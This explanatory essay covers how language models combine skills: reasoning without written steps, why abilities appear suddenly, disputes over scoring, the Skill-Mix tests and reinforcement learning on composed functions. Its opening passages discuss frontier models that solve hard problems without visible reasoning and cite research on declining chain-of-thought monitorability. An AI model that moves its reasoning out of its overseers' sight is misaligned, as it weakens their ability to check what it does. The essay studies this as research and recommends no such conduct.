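Two-step questions are much simpler than the problems that made language models impressive. Written reasoning probably accounts for most of models' success on those harder problems. *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, by the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, measured the length of task, in human working time, that a model can complete in half of its attempts without writing any reasoning. This length doubled about once a year. An earlier estimate for software tasks, with written reasoning allowed, had a doubling time of 182 days. The two trends separate after GPT-4, and Redwood Research concludes that most of the gains since then have come from written reasoning. The two estimates used different kinds of task, which could explain some of the difference.

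Newer models have narrowed the difference in at least one area. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), reported that frontier models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning. In *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), the Chinese news site Ifeng (凤凰网) gives figures from the institute's mathematics test. Without written working, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student an estimated 40 minutes, while the limit for earlier models was about 6 minutes. That is nearly three doublings, which would have taken almost three years on Redwood Research's trend. The tests are too different for an exact comparison, but the older trend may understate what the newest models can do.

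The ability to reason without written steps seems to come largely from basic training. *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (Wang, Low and colleagues at OpenAI, 2026) found that this ability improves as perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, falls. The LessWrong post *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) collects further evidence that the two are strongly correlated. The correlation doesn't show whether models with lower perplexity are better at carrying out steps internally, or know more facts and methods and so need fewer steps.

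Wang and colleagues also found that some changes to a model's architecture help. One candidate is looping, in which a model runs the same layers several times before it writes a token, so it can take more steps in sequence without writing anything. Redwood Research's *An operationalization of opaque serial depth* proposes measuring this capacity by the length of the longest computation that doesn't pass through something readable, such as a written token. According to press reports, GPT-6 Astra uses looping. But OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said that the computational depth of current frontier models, including Astra, is within a factor of two of GPT-4's. If so, greater depth could explain only part of the improvement, and these models must be doing more with each layer.

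Shorter written reasoning is weak evidence that a model has started doing steps internally instead of writing them down. Machine-learning writer Sebastian Raschka argues that stronger models write less because they make fewer mistakes and go back less often, in an essay that 华尔街见闻 published in Chinese as *万字详解GPT-6 Astra* (2026). Similarly, someone who divides 96 by 16 correctly the first time writes less than someone who tries 5, then 7, then 6, without skipping a step of the calculation.

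None of this refutes the claim that models get their abilities by combining simple steps, because the claim doesn't require them to write the steps down. Texas was an intermediate step in the Dallas question even though the model never wrote it. But the claim is much harder to check when the steps are internal. A model that solves a 40-minute problem immediately might be composing many small operations, or it might be recognising a type of problem and applying a method it learned as a single unit, like the pairs in Matsutani and colleagues' experiment. Its answer would be the same either way. To show that composition is responsible, researchers would have to find the intermediate results inside the network, change them, and check that the answer changes accordingly, as Anthropic did when it replaced Texas with California. For a long mathematics problem, they would first need to know which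 intermediate results to look for, and these may not be the ones a person would write down.

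## Why can an ability appear suddenly?

A model that solves a problem in steps, written or internal, can go wrong at any of them. This offers a simple explanation of why some abilities seem to appear suddenly. Suppose a task takes n steps, the model does each step correctly with probability p, and mistakes at different steps are independent. The model then gets all n steps right with probability pⁿ. If a single wrong step spoils the answer, pⁿ is also the probability of solving the task. For ten steps, such as ten swaps of the five objects, the probabilities are as follows.

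| Step accuracy, p | Chance of getting all ten steps right |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.1% |
| 0.8 | 11% |
| 0.9 | 35% |
| 0.95 | 60% |
| 0.99 | 90% |

A model that improves from 0.5 to 0.8 on each step still fails almost nine tasks in ten. The next improvement, from 0.8 to 0.95, is half as large but raises the success rate from 11% to 60%. Early progress may also not show up on a test. A model with a 0.1% success rate has about a 91% chance of scoring zero on 100 questions, and researchers would probably record the ability as absent.

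Real steps differ in difficulty, and their errors are often related. The formula also assumes that the model never notices and corrects a mistake, an assumption that matters a great deal for long chains.

### From GPT-3's sums to coloured triangles

GPT-3's arithmetic roughly fits this explanation. Its jump on three-digit sums came at 13 billion parameters, and Wei and colleagues, in their survey of emergence, put its jump on four- and five-digit sums at 175 billion. Longer sums take more steps, so the ability to do them should appear later. But LaMDA needed 68 billion parameters for the three-digit jump, so the threshold depends on the model as well as the task.

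People discussed the idea on internet forums before researchers tested it systematically. In a comment on the post *larger language models may disappoint you* (nost, 2021), a user called janus imagined a 100-token task that fails if any token is bad. A model that chooses acceptable tokens 90% of the time would almost never complete the task. At 99% it would succeed 37% of the time, and at 99.9% about 90% of the time. janus therefore expected models' abilities to jump suddenly even if their accuracy on single steps improved gradually.

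The post's author replied that ordinary writing also takes many steps, yet its quality improves smoothly with model size. An odd word seldom ruins a paragraph, and even small models choose acceptable words nearly every time. So the formula predicts a jump only if a single mistake ruins the answer and p passes through the right range as models grow. The author also suggested that the formula could apply inside the network when a model answers a sum immediately.

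BIG-bench, a set of 204 tasks that 450 researchers put together to test language models, provided broader evidence in 2022. According to *Artificial Scientific Discovery* (2024), a thesis by one of the contributors, performance improved gradually on tasks that relied on knowledge or memorisation. Sudden improvements came on tasks with several steps or components, or with "brittle" scoring, where a small change in the output can turn a failure into a success.

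In *Compositional Abilities Emerge Multiplicatively*, Okawa, Lubana and colleagues (2023) then produced a jump in a system small enough to study closely. They trained image-generating diffusion models on pictures of a single shape that was a circle or a triangle, red or blue, and large or small. The training pictures covered four of the eight combinations. None showed a small blue triangle, which differed from every trained combination in at least two properties.

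Okawa and colleagues trained three classifiers, for shape, colour and size, to score the models' attempts at drawing a small blue triangle. Progress looked smooth when they added the three results, but when they multiplied them, the score stayed low and then rose suddenly. The models drew rough shapes and sizes by the 4th pass through the data, but didn't reliably make small triangles blue until about the 40th, apparently because red was more common in the training pictures. Multiplication explains why a small red triangle scored so low, but the jump came when it did because the models were slow to get the colour right. In the table above, by contrast, every step improves together.

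Okawa and colleagues also proposed a formula for skills that a model learns at random moments and never forgets. If q is the chance of learning a particular skill in each period of training, the probability that the model has learned it after t periods is 1 − (1 − q)ᵗ, and the probability that it has learned all n skills is (1 − (1 − q)ᵗ)ⁿ. Here are the results for ten skills and q = 5%.

| Periods of training | Chance of knowing one particular skill | Chance of knowing all ten |
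|---|---|---|
| 20 | 64% | 1% |
| 50 | 92% | 45% |
| 100 | 99% | 94% |

The waiting time grows only with the logarithm of the number of skills. A model takes 53 periods to reach an even chance of knowing all of ten skills, and 97 periods for a hundred, so a model that has just mastered ten-skill tasks might not be far from mastering much harder ones. But the formula assumes that a model can combine skills as soon as it knows them all, which is part of what a composition theory has to show. Okawa and colleagues warn against applying their results directly to large models.

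### The dispute over scoring

The way a test awards marks can make gradual progress look like a jump. *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) argued that this accounts for many of the reported jumps. For example, a model might work out a sum with a five-digit answer, with chance p of getting each digit right. As p rises from 0.5 to 0.7 to 0.9, the average number of wrong digits falls steadily from 2.5 to 1.5 to 0.5, while the chance that the same answer is completely correct rises from 3% to 17% to 59%.

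Schaeffer and colleagues checked this by having four GPT-3 models, with 350 million to 175 billion parameters, multiply two-digit numbers and add four-digit numbers. When only exact answers counted, performance on answers of four or five digits jumped. When the researchers counted how many tokens they would have to change to correct each answer, the same outputs showed smooth improvement. They also generated more test problems and found that even the smallest model did better than chance. Accuracy fell roughly geometrically as answers got longer, as pⁿ predicts, although the researchers acknowledge that the errors are not independent.

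Researchers could also create jumps on purpose by changing how they scored a task. Some small networks improved gradually at classifying handwritten characters, but seemed to acquire the ability suddenly when researchers gave credit only for several correct classifications in a row.

More than 92% of the emergent abilities that researchers had claimed on BIG-bench appeared under two kinds of score. One was exact match, as in the arithmetic tests. The other was multiple choice, which gives a mark if the model assigns the highest probability to the right option. If there are two options, a model that gives the right one a probability of 45% gets nothing, while a slightly better model that gives it 55% gets full marks. This jump doesn't involve multiplying steps. Windows on Theory's *Emergent abilities and grokking* (2023) compares such thresholds to a one-metre hurdle, which an athlete whose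 jumps are getting gradually higher eventually clears. So even if Schaeffer and colleagues are right about scoring, many of the jumps they explain are not evidence for composition.

The main reply is that people often care about the strict score. Wei, in *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities*, points out that someone who asks for 15 + 23 wants 38, and partial credit for 37 seems unhelpful. This applies even more to a proof, which fails if one essential step is false, or to a program that crashes because of one wrong line. For these tasks, the jump in usefulness is real even when the underlying improvement is smooth.

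That reply doesn't show that anything inside the model changed suddenly. A smoother score would still be valuable if it let researchers predict the strict one, and Wei agrees, but he had seen no substantial evidence that it could. In Quanta Magazine's *How Quickly Do Large Language Models Learn Unexpected Skills?*, Tianshi Li, a computer scientist at Northeastern University, made the related point that Schaeffer and colleagues don't explain how to predict which scores will jump, or when. Prediction is hardest for the most interesting tasks. Anyone can list the steps in a ten-swap problem and measure p, but nobody knows how many steps an unsolved mathematics problem requires or what they involve.

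Some jumps also remain when researchers use a continuous score:

- Wei's example is converting phonetic symbols into ordinary spelling, where the models' prediction error itself has a sharp bend.
- *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) examined two large multiple-choice tests, MMLU and C-Eval. Accuracy, the probability of the right answer and the Brier score, a measure of squared error, all began to improve only once the model's general prediction error fell below a certain level. Schaeffer and colleagues had found the opposite for LaMDA on BIG-bench tasks, where switching to the Brier score removed the jumps.
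- *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, adds modular arithmetic and questions about the periodic table. It also criticises the token-counting score for rewarding answers that look similar to the right one, whether or not the model reasoned well.

Wei and colleagues had already noted in their survey that strict marking of final answers can't explain why the quality of the intermediate steps suddenly rises above chance. The formula pⁿ takes the step accuracy p as given, so if p itself jumps, something else must be responsible.

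### Skills that become connected

Alternatively, an ability may appear suddenly because a model's skills become connected at about the same time. Nayak and Varshney (2024), in *An Information Theory of Compute-Optimal Size Scaling, Emergence, and Plateaus*, treat skills as points in a network and link two skills if they appear together often enough in the model's training texts. They assume that a model can also combine skills that are linked only through other skills. For example, a model that can combine algebra with physics, and physics with cooking, can also combine algebra with cooking.

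A random network of skills has a threshold at an average of one link per skill. Below it, the skills form many small, separate groups, and the chance that any path joins two randomly chosen skills is close to zero. Above it, a single large group appears and grows quickly. At 1.5 links per skill, this group contains about 58% of a large set of skills, and two randomly chosen skills both belong to it about 34% of the time. At 2 links per skill, those figures rise to about 80% and 64%. So although more training data adds links gradually, the ability to combine most pairs of skills arrives quickly. In Arora and Goyal's theory, by contrast, the number of skills a model can combine grows without any such threshold.

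The network also has several levels, with advanced skills depending on simpler ones. Each level can have its own threshold, so performance could plateau and then jump again. The account is elegant but depends heavily on the assumption that links carry over, so that if one skill is linked to a second and the second to a third, the first is also linked to the third. A person who has seen algebra used in physics and physics used in cookery would not necessarily know how to use algebra in a recipe, and a language model might not either.

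### A new mechanism inside the network

An ability may also appear suddenly because training builds a mechanism the model lacked. The best-known example is the induction head, an attention pattern that finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and predicts that the same token will follow it again. If "Mrs Dursley" appeared earlier in the text, an induction head helps the model predict "Dursley" the next time it reads "Mrs". According to *A Review of Developmental Interpretability in Large Language Models* (2025), Olsson and colleagues studied 34 transformers in 2022 and found an abrupt change in every one with more than one layer, after roughly 2.5 to 5 billion tokens of training. Measured by prediction error, which is continuous, the models' benefit from earlier text rose from less than 0.15 to about 0.4 nats just as induction heads formed.

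An induction head is itself a small composition. One attention head records which token came before each position, and a head in a later layer uses that information to find the match. This account is therefore compatible with composition, but it suggests that the important parts may be much smaller than a line of arithmetic, and that a model may acquire them abruptly.

Baherwani, Chen and colleagues tested whether such patterns cause new abilities (*Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, 2026). They used Pythia, a family of models with copies saved throughout training, and examined ten training runs at each of five sizes, from 14 to 410 million parameters. In one task, the model saw the numbers from 1 to 9, then the numbers from 1 to 8, and had to write 9. The probability of the right answer stayed very low and then jumped between one saved copy and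 the next.

Baherwani and colleagues took the attention patterns of the 16 most influential heads from the copy of the model after the jump and imposed them on the copy before it. This recovered most of the ability, although the rest of the earlier network was unchanged. The other parts of the network that the ability needs must have been largely in place before the jump, when the model was not yet attending to the right tokens.

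Baherwani and colleagues found the same obstacle in a set of parity problems, each with three relevant bits out of 16. A small transformer learned the outputs in sudden jumps. When the researchers directed its attention to the relevant bits, it learned smoothly and almost immediately. The intermediate line in Yang and colleagues' parity experiment helped GPT-4o in a similar way.

This is stronger evidence than a jump on a graph, because the researchers intervened and the ability appeared. But the models were tiny by current standards. Most saved copies were also 1,000 training steps apart, so a change that took several hundred steps would look instantaneous.

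### Luck in training

Some of the smaller Pythia models never learned the repetition task, while others of the same size did, even though they differed only in their random starting point. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) studied this variation in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* by training small transformers from hundreds of random starts. The models practised adding numbers of up to 35 digits and then had to add 40-digit numbers.

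At many sizes, the models fell into two clusters, those that mostly succeeded and those that mostly failed. The share of successful models grew gradually with size, but the most common result jumped once successes outnumbered failures. Researchers usually train one model of each size, so they could see a sharp threshold where the chance of success had risen only modestly.

The product rule alone doesn't explain these clusters. It exaggerates small differences in step accuracy, so over 40 digits, accuracies of 0.95 and 0.99 give success rates of 13% and 67%. But if step accuracy varied smoothly between runs, we would expect many results in between. Zhao and colleagues also replaced exact match with a continuous measure, the model's error on its worst token, and still found two clusters, so the runs had learned different things.

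There was also a real threshold, but at a smaller size than a single series of models would suggest. No model with fewer than three layers or fewer than two attention heads per layer succeeded. Above that minimum, a few succeeded, but most did so only at considerably larger sizes.

A second experiment used a real language model, Qwen2.5, with 0.5 billion parameters. Zhao and colleagues reset parts of its last layers in 80 different ways, then retrained each version on news text mixed with 10% MMLU questions. One cluster of versions scored close to zero, below the 25% expected from guessing, because they failed to answer in the multiple-choice format. This shows that when a model lacks a component as simple as writing a valid letter, the test can hide its other abilities. The remaining versions scored 25% or more. When the experiment used a model with 1.5 billion parameters, every version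 scored about 25% or higher.

### What would tell the explanations apart

The most direct test is to measure the individual steps before, during and after the jump, and to repeat the training from several random starts. The explanations predict roughly the following.

| Explanation | Individual steps before the jump | Several runs of the same size |
|---|---|---|
| Multiplied steps | Improving gradually, with a product that matches the success rate on the whole task | Similar results |
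| Connected skills | Already good, but many pairs don't work together | Similar results if the training texts are the same |
| New mechanism | At least one stays poor and then improves suddenly | Some succeed and others fail |

These can also occur together. If a new attention pattern raises the accuracy of a step from 0.8 to 0.95, a task that uses the step ten times will show a much larger jump in accuracy.

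Researchers can also test these explanations by changing the model or its training data. If a new mechanism is responsible, moving it into an earlier copy of the model should make the ability appear earlier, as it did in Pythia. If links between skills matter, removing the texts that connect two groups of skills should prevent the model from combining them, while leaving each skill intact. If multiplication alone explains the jump, p and n should be enough to predict the result.

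Improving a model's accuracy on each step is sometimes clearly not enough for it to perform the steps in sequence. *Representation-Aligned Auxiliary Supervision for Language Model Adaptation* (2026) describes training Qwen3-8B on three separate tasks: converting a chess position from compact notation into a board drawn in text characters, reasoning about such drawings, and converting them back. When the model had to do all three in sequence, it scored close to zero. If it could do each part 90% of the time, the formula would predict 73%, and a model trained on the full sequence scored 91%. Training on separate parts may have taught the model to stop after one, much like the rigid pairs in Matsutani and colleagues' arithmetic.

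Some of these tests are hardly practical for the largest models. Zhao and colleagues reset a few layers of a finished model because training many large models from scratch would have cost too much. A company that trains its biggest model only once can't tell whether a new ability appeared because the model crossed a threshold or because that run was lucky.

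## Can models combine skills they never saw combined?

Qwen3-8B learned three chess tasks but couldn't do them one after another. Yet chatbots seem to combine other skills freely. In *A Theory for Emergence of Complex Skills in Language Models*, Arora and Goyal (2023) asked a chatbot for a couple of lines that showed four skills, including simple physics and the interpretation of a pronoun, and then told it to add hip-hop. It wrote about a man listening to music as the sun set over a city. It is hard to check whether the training data contained anything similar, because companies rarely publish that data and no one could read it all. Arora and Goyal instead looked for a mathematical reason why large models should be able to handle combinations they have never seen.

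### A theory of skills and texts

In Arora and Goyal's theory, understanding a short text requires some of a large set of skills. Their example is a sentence from the computer scientist Terry Winograd: "The city councilmen refused the demonstrators a permit because they feared violence." To work out who "they" are, a reader has to interpret a pronoun, understand "because" and know something about councils and demonstrations. One can draw the theory as a graph with skills on one side, texts on the other, and a line from each text to every skill it needs. Arora and Goyal assume that every text needs the same number of skills and that these are chosen at random.

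Arora and Goyal then connect skills to a model's prediction error. Some of this error is unavoidable, since most sentences can continue in several ways. The rest, called excess entropy, reflects what the model has failed to understand. They imagine adding multiple-choice questions to each text, such as "Who feared violence?", and assume that a model's error on these questions closely follows its excess entropy. A model's competence on a skill is its success rate on the questions for texts that need that skill. For a group of skills, only texts that need all of them count.

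Suppose a model makes mistakes on 10% of texts. Its error rate on some skills may be much higher, because the texts it gets wrong may tend to need the same skills. But if each text's skills are chosen at random, there is a limit to how much the mistakes can concentrate on particular skills. With eight skills per text, Arora and Goyal's formula implies that at least 80% of skills have an error rate of no more than about 31%, whichever texts the model gets wrong.

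The argument for single skills extends to combinations if we join the texts at random in twos. Each double text needs 16 skills, which can be sorted into eight pairs, so double texts relate to pairs of skills just as single texts relate to single skills. A double text counts as wrong if either half contains a mistake, which at most doubles the error rate. If the model's error rate on single texts falls to 5%, its error rate on double texts is at most 10%. The same guarantee then applies to pairs of skills, so at least 80% of them have an error rate of no more than about 31%. For the guarantee to apply to groups of four skills, the error rate on single texts has to fall to 2.5%.

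Arora and Goyal take the rate of improvement from a scaling law, an empirical formula for how prediction error falls as models grow. Ten times the parameters and ten times the data roughly halve the excess entropy. A model that is competent on single skills should therefore be equally competent on pairs after one such increase, on groups of four after two, and on groups of eight after three. They describe this as almost as fast as the improvement on single skills. That seems fair given how quickly the number of groups grows with group size, but each doubling of the group size still requires ten times the parameters and ten times the data.

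The argument depends mainly on two assumptions, one of which is that skills are mixed at random. Arora and Goyal's general theorem allows some skills to be more common than others, but still selects each one independently. *Towards Compositional Generalization of LLMs via Skill Taxonomy Guided Data Synthesis* (Wei, Du and colleagues, 2026) instead describes real data as having skills that occur together in clusters, with most complex combinations being rare. If algebra usually appears with physics and hardly ever with poetry, a model could fail at every text that combines algebra with poetry with little effect on its average error.

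The other is that the scaling law holds for new text. If most new texts contain new combinations of skills, low error on them already means that the model copes with new combinations. The theorem shows that this success must extend to most skills and most groups, but it doesn't explain how a network achieves it. Arora and Goyal see avoiding the question of mechanism as an advantage, but it also means that their theory gives little support to the mechanism claim.

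### Counting the combinations

Their counting argument needs fewer assumptions. There are about 4 × 10¹⁴ ways to choose four skills from 10,000. A training corpus of 10 trillion tokens, cut into texts of 100 tokens, contains 10¹¹ texts. If each text uses eight skills, it contains 70 groups of four, so the whole corpus contains at most 7 × 10¹² groups, or less than 2% of them. A model that is competent on even a tenth of all groups must therefore be competent on many that never appeared in its training data.

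The margin depends on how many skills each text uses. If each text uses 20 skills, it shows 4,845 groups of four, and the corpus could in principle cover every possible group of four. The argument still holds for larger groups. There are about 2.5 × 10²⁷ possible groups of eight, and the corpus could show only about 10¹⁶ of them even at 20 skills per text.

Establishing that a model is competent on a tenth of the groups requires testing it on groups picked at random, since the count can't show this.

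### Tests with random skills

*Skill-Mix* (Yu, Kaur and colleagues, 2023) tests this with 100 topics and 101 language skills, most of them from rhetoric, logic and everyday reasoning. The model is given a random topic and a few random skills, and must write a short text on the topic that shows every skill, using fewer sentences than there are skills. One request was for three sentences about duelling that showed self-serving bias, a metaphor, a statistical syllogism and common-knowledge physics. GPT-4's duellist called his victory "as certain as an object's fall to the ground" and blamed any defeat on uneven terrain. GPT-4 used four sentences, but corrected this when asked to check. The researchers themselves needed more than seven minutes on average for a request with four skills.

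GPT-4 also graded the answers. The table gives the share of requests on which the best of three attempts earned full marks. In the stricter version, a text got no credit for a skill it mentioned by name, and the researchers removed the 17 most common skills.

| Skills requested | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2-70B | 28% | 2% | 0% | – | – |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 53% | 20% | 8% | 4% | – |
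| GPT-4 | 94% | 68% | 52% | 36% | 29% |
| GPT-4, stricter version | 95% | 66% | 48% | 12% | 8% |

GPT-4's scores fall faster than they would if it succeeded or failed at each skill independently. In that case, 94% with two skills would imply about 83% with six. Combining the skills therefore seems to be difficult in itself.

To find out whether GPT-4 had produced anything new, Yu and colleagues estimated that at most 7% of possible requests for five skills, and 0.1% for six, had a matching text in a large public corpus. GPT-4 succeeded more often than that on the stricter version of the test, so some of its successes must have been new. The result for five skills is fragile, because GPT-4 scored only 12% and Zhao, Kaur and colleagues (2024), in *Can Models Learn Skill Composition from Examples?*, put the limit at 11% for a corpus of two trillion tokens. The margin for six skills is much larger.

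But these estimates count a text as a match only if it is also about the right topic. Without that condition, the limit for six skills rises from 0.1% to about 45%, far above GPT-4's 8%. The stricter list has only 84 skills, which make about 400 million groups of six, and the corpus has up to 50 billion sentences. So the test is good evidence that GPT-4 could apply a combination of skills to a topic where it had never seen that combination, but much weaker evidence that the skills had never occurred together. The calculation also assumes that skills occur independently, which the researchers checked only for pairs.

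The answers are also hard to grade. When five researchers graded them by hand, their grades differed from one another by more than their average differed from GPT-4's grades. LLaMA-2, the second grader, was more generous, especially to other LLaMA-2 models. Researchers still use the test. *Skill Neologisms* (2026) describes an experiment with a 3-billion-parameter Llama model and GPT-5 as the grader.

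Zhao and colleagues asked whether smaller models could learn to combine skills from examples. They had GPT-4 write about 14,000 texts, each showing one, two or three skills, and fine-tuned two small models on them. The texts with two or three skills used only literary and rhetorical skills. Another 48 skills, from areas such as logic, physics and reasoning about other people's minds, appeared only in one-skill texts. The success rates of LLaMA-2-13B on these 48 skills were as follows.

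| Skills requested | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 46% | 28% | 4% | 1% | 0% |
| After texts with one skill | 87% | 43% | 5% | 1% | 0% |
| After texts with one to three skills | 96% | 78% | 37% | 9% | 2% |

The middle row shows that training on single skills nearly doubled the model's success with one skill but hardly affected its success with three. Training it to combine literary skills did improve its ability to combine logical ones, and to combine four skills at a time, which it had never been trained to do. Mistral-7B's success with four skills rose even more, from 1% to 26%. LLaMA-2-13B showed the same pattern on the full list of skills when Claude 3 Opus was the grader instead of GPT-4, so GPT-4's bias toward texts like its own can't explain the gain.

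Zhao and colleagues conclude that the models had learned a general ability to combine skills. The results also fit a more modest reading, that the models had learned to write a particular kind of text, a few dense sentences that work through a checklist. The researchers acknowledge that all the skills were fairly closely related. The improvement also depends on the model already having each skill. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* reports that practice on basic skills helped only a little when the new task also required an operation the model had never practised.

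### Familiar fragments

While Yu and colleagues were testing prose, Dziri, Lu and colleagues were testing the same generation of models on arithmetic and logic puzzles. In *Faith and Fate* (2023), they found that GPT-4 correctly multiplied two three-digit numbers only 59% of the time. Its accuracy fell towards zero on larger numbers and on larger puzzles, in which a solver uses clues to work out who lives in which house and owns which pet.

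"Faith and Fate" (Dziri et al., 2023) describes each problem as a graph of small operations. For example, to multiply 49 by 7, you multiply 7 by 9 to get 63, write 3, carry 6, multiply 7 by 4 to get 28, and add the 6 to get 34, which gives 343. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-3 on about 1.8 million multiplications. It became almost perfect at problems of the sizes it had trained on, but failed at larger ones. It still failed at them when the training examples wrote out every step, and when training continued far beyond the point where accuracy stopped improving. The extended training cost $50,000 for direct answers and $40,000 for written steps.

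Dziri and colleagues argue that the models were matching fragments of a calculation to ones they had seen in training. Parts of a new calculation appeared in the training data significantly more often when the model got the problem right than when it got it wrong. The models had also picked up shortcuts. The last digit of a product depends only on the last digits of the two numbers, so a model can get that digit right without doing the rest of the multiplication. On one problem size that was new to the model, 82% of the correct final answers came with at least one mistake in the written working.

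That last figure is hard to explain if the model calculates its answer from the steps it writes. The evidence from frequency is weaker, because a model that had learned the general method but carried out some operations unreliably would also do best on the operations it had practised most. The researchers couldn't look inside the models, and they describe their result as a correlation.

They also found that most mistaken values came from correct operations on wrong earlier values, and took this as a sign that the models could do single steps but not compose them. A simpler explanation is that one wrong step can make several later values wrong even when the model composes the steps correctly. If a model calculates 49 × 7 and its only mistake is writing 7 × 9 = 54, four later values will be wrong. It will write 4 instead of 3, carry 5 instead of 6, get 33 instead of 34, and answer 334 instead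 of 343.

Newer models have beaten many of these scores. *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (2026) reports that most models now solve more than 90% of three-digit multiplications without writing any steps, but frontier models still can't solve five-digit ones unless they write out their working. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) reports that frontier models stayed above 50% up to eight digits, smaller models collapsed at four, and all of them failed at 15. GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro both scored 97% on a 2026 set of logic problems partly based on the same kind of house-and-pet puzzle.

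So Dziri and colleagues were wrong if we read them as saying that transformers can't do these tasks. Accuracy still falls as the problems get larger, though the decline now starts at larger sizes. A person who knows long multiplication could do a 15-digit problem with enough patience, because it uses the same operations as a three-digit one. We can't tell from the scores alone whether the models know the method but make too many slips, or still depend on familiar fragments and now have more of them.

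### Examples in the prompt

A prompt can also introduce new skills to a model without further training. In *Can Language Models Compose Skills In-Context?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025) used invented symbols to test whether 12 open models could combine such skills. An asterisk before two words meant the model should replace each with its opposite, so "\* Dry Lie" became "Wet Stand". A hash sign after them meant it should swap their order, so "Sad Less #" became "Less Sad". For "\* Rich Humble #", the model had to do both and answer "Proud Poor".

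The prompts included examples of each operation alone and of the two together. Only examples of the combined task helped, and more examples of the single operations usually made the models worse. The average accuracy of Llama-13B across all tasks fell by 7.5% when the number of examples for each single operation rose from 2 to 30. The models often did just one of the two operations, and more examples of an operation made them more likely to choose it. They seemed to match each problem to the most similar task rather than apply the operation for each of the two symbols.

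Writing out the steps didn't reliably solve this. Given "\* Grow Respect #", one model correctly wrote "Shrink Disrespect" as its first step. It then had only to swap the words, but it also reversed their meanings again and ended with "Respect Grow". Liu and colleagues then labelled every example with the step it belonged to and marked the missing steps with question marks. With 30 examples of each single operation and two of the combination, average accuracy changed as follows for three of the larger models.

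| Model | No steps | Written steps | Labelled steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 70B | 81% | 78% | 87% |
| Mistral 8x7B | 71% | 78% | 88% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 77% | 92% | 91% |

Most of the models did better when labels told them where each skill belonged. This suggests that they had trouble seeing how the task was organised, as well as trouble with the operations. Llama 3.3, the newest of the three, did just as well with ordinary written steps. Liu and colleagues did not test the most powerful models of the time, such as GPT-5, which may already have had less trouble.

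### Paragraphs and chains

In prose, the writer can choose a situation that suits the skills. GPT-4 could invent a boastful duellist whose falling object served as both the physics and part of the metaphor. If the syllogism had failed, the metaphor would still have worked. In a multiplication, the order matters because each operation needs the result of an earlier one, and there is only one right answer. Arora and Goyal's theorem doesn't distinguish between these cases, because it doesn't account for the order in which a task uses its skills.

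Some evidence suggests that the two abilities are different. *Do Large Language Models Have Compositional Ability?* (2024), which introduced the tasks that Liu and colleagues used, found that models did fairly well when each skill applied to a separate part of the input, and that larger models did better. When the task required several steps of reasoning, models usually did poorly and size generally didn't help. Yu and colleagues found that Qwen-14B was worse than LLaMA-2-70B at combining skills in prose, although it was better at the word problems in GSM8K. They suspect that developers trained some models too narrowly for popular tests. But we would see the same result if writing a dense paragraph and solving a word problem drew on partly different abilities.

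*Toward Skill-Native LLMs* (He, Yang et al., 2026) provides the best recent test of chains. It built tasks of 2 to 10 steps from 558 skills. Each step depended on the previous answer and came from a different field. For example, a model might have to solve a mathematical problem, use the result to plan a schedule, and then extract information from that schedule. The paper compared accuracy per step in these chains with accuracy on similar questions that used only one skill. The averages below cover coding, logic, mathematics, planning and science.

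| Model | One skill | Chain of different skills |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 82% | 76% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 75% | 71% |
| GPT-5.5 | 73% | 68% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 30% | 20% |
| Qwen3-4B | 28% | 16% |

The strongest models lost only about five percentage points, so they could carry results from one kind of task into another. The table doesn't show how often they completed a whole chain. Even if switching skills causes no errors, a long chain may lower accuracy because the model has more text to process or because an early mistake affects later steps.

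But He and colleagues also found that late in a chain, models tended to keep using the skill from the previous step. After a geometry question, one model gave another short number when the next step required a passage of creative writing. Among the strongest models, choosing the wrong skill roughly halved accuracy on that step. A request for a paragraph with four named skills can't test whether a model chooses the right skill, because the skills are already given.

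## Does training on the parts teach the whole?

In Zhao and colleagues' experiment, fine-tuning on single skills hardly improved a model's ability to combine three of them. Reinforcement learning might do better, because the model can come across combinations that no example showed. Some researchers think reinforcement learning builds new abilities by composing old ones, while others think it only makes a model more likely to produce solutions it could already produce occasionally.

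Yue and colleagues (2025) are usually cited for the sceptical view. They compared models before and after reinforcement learning by pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves in at least one of k attempts. As Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026) summarise it in *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, Yue and colleagues argue that training often improves success with few attempts without extending what the model can solve with many.

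Suppose a model solves a problem in 1% of its attempts, and reinforcement learning raises this to 60%. The difference is large with one attempt, but with 1,000 attempts both versions are almost certain to succeed at least once, so their pass@1000 scores are nearly the same. If every problem follows this pattern, training has made correct solutions more frequent without making any new problem solvable.

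### Functions inside functions

Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, suspected that such tests relied on problems the original models could already solve with enough tries, so that reinforcement learning would put little pressure on them to learn anything new. To create a task that no model could have seen before, they wrote 25 short functions that change a string of characters and gave them meaningless names. For example, func_16 removes repeated neighbours, turning "aab" into "ab", and func_15 puts each character between angle marks, turning "ab" into "«a»«b»". Applying func_16 and then func_15 to "aab" gives "«a»«b»", while the opposite order gives "«a»«a»«b»".

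Yuan and colleagues first trained Llama 3.1, a model with 8 billion parameters, on all 25 functions separately. They used rejection fine-tuning, in which a model generates solutions and then trains on the correct ones. They gave the model the definitions while it generated solutions but left them out of the training examples, so it had to memorise what each function name meant. In the next stage, they trained separate copies of the model on either single functions or pairs, rewarding only the correct final string. The test problems used functions that did not appear in this stage.

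| Second stage of training | Two functions | Three functions |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning on single functions | under 25% | near 0% |
| Reinforcement learning on pairs | 64% | 27% |
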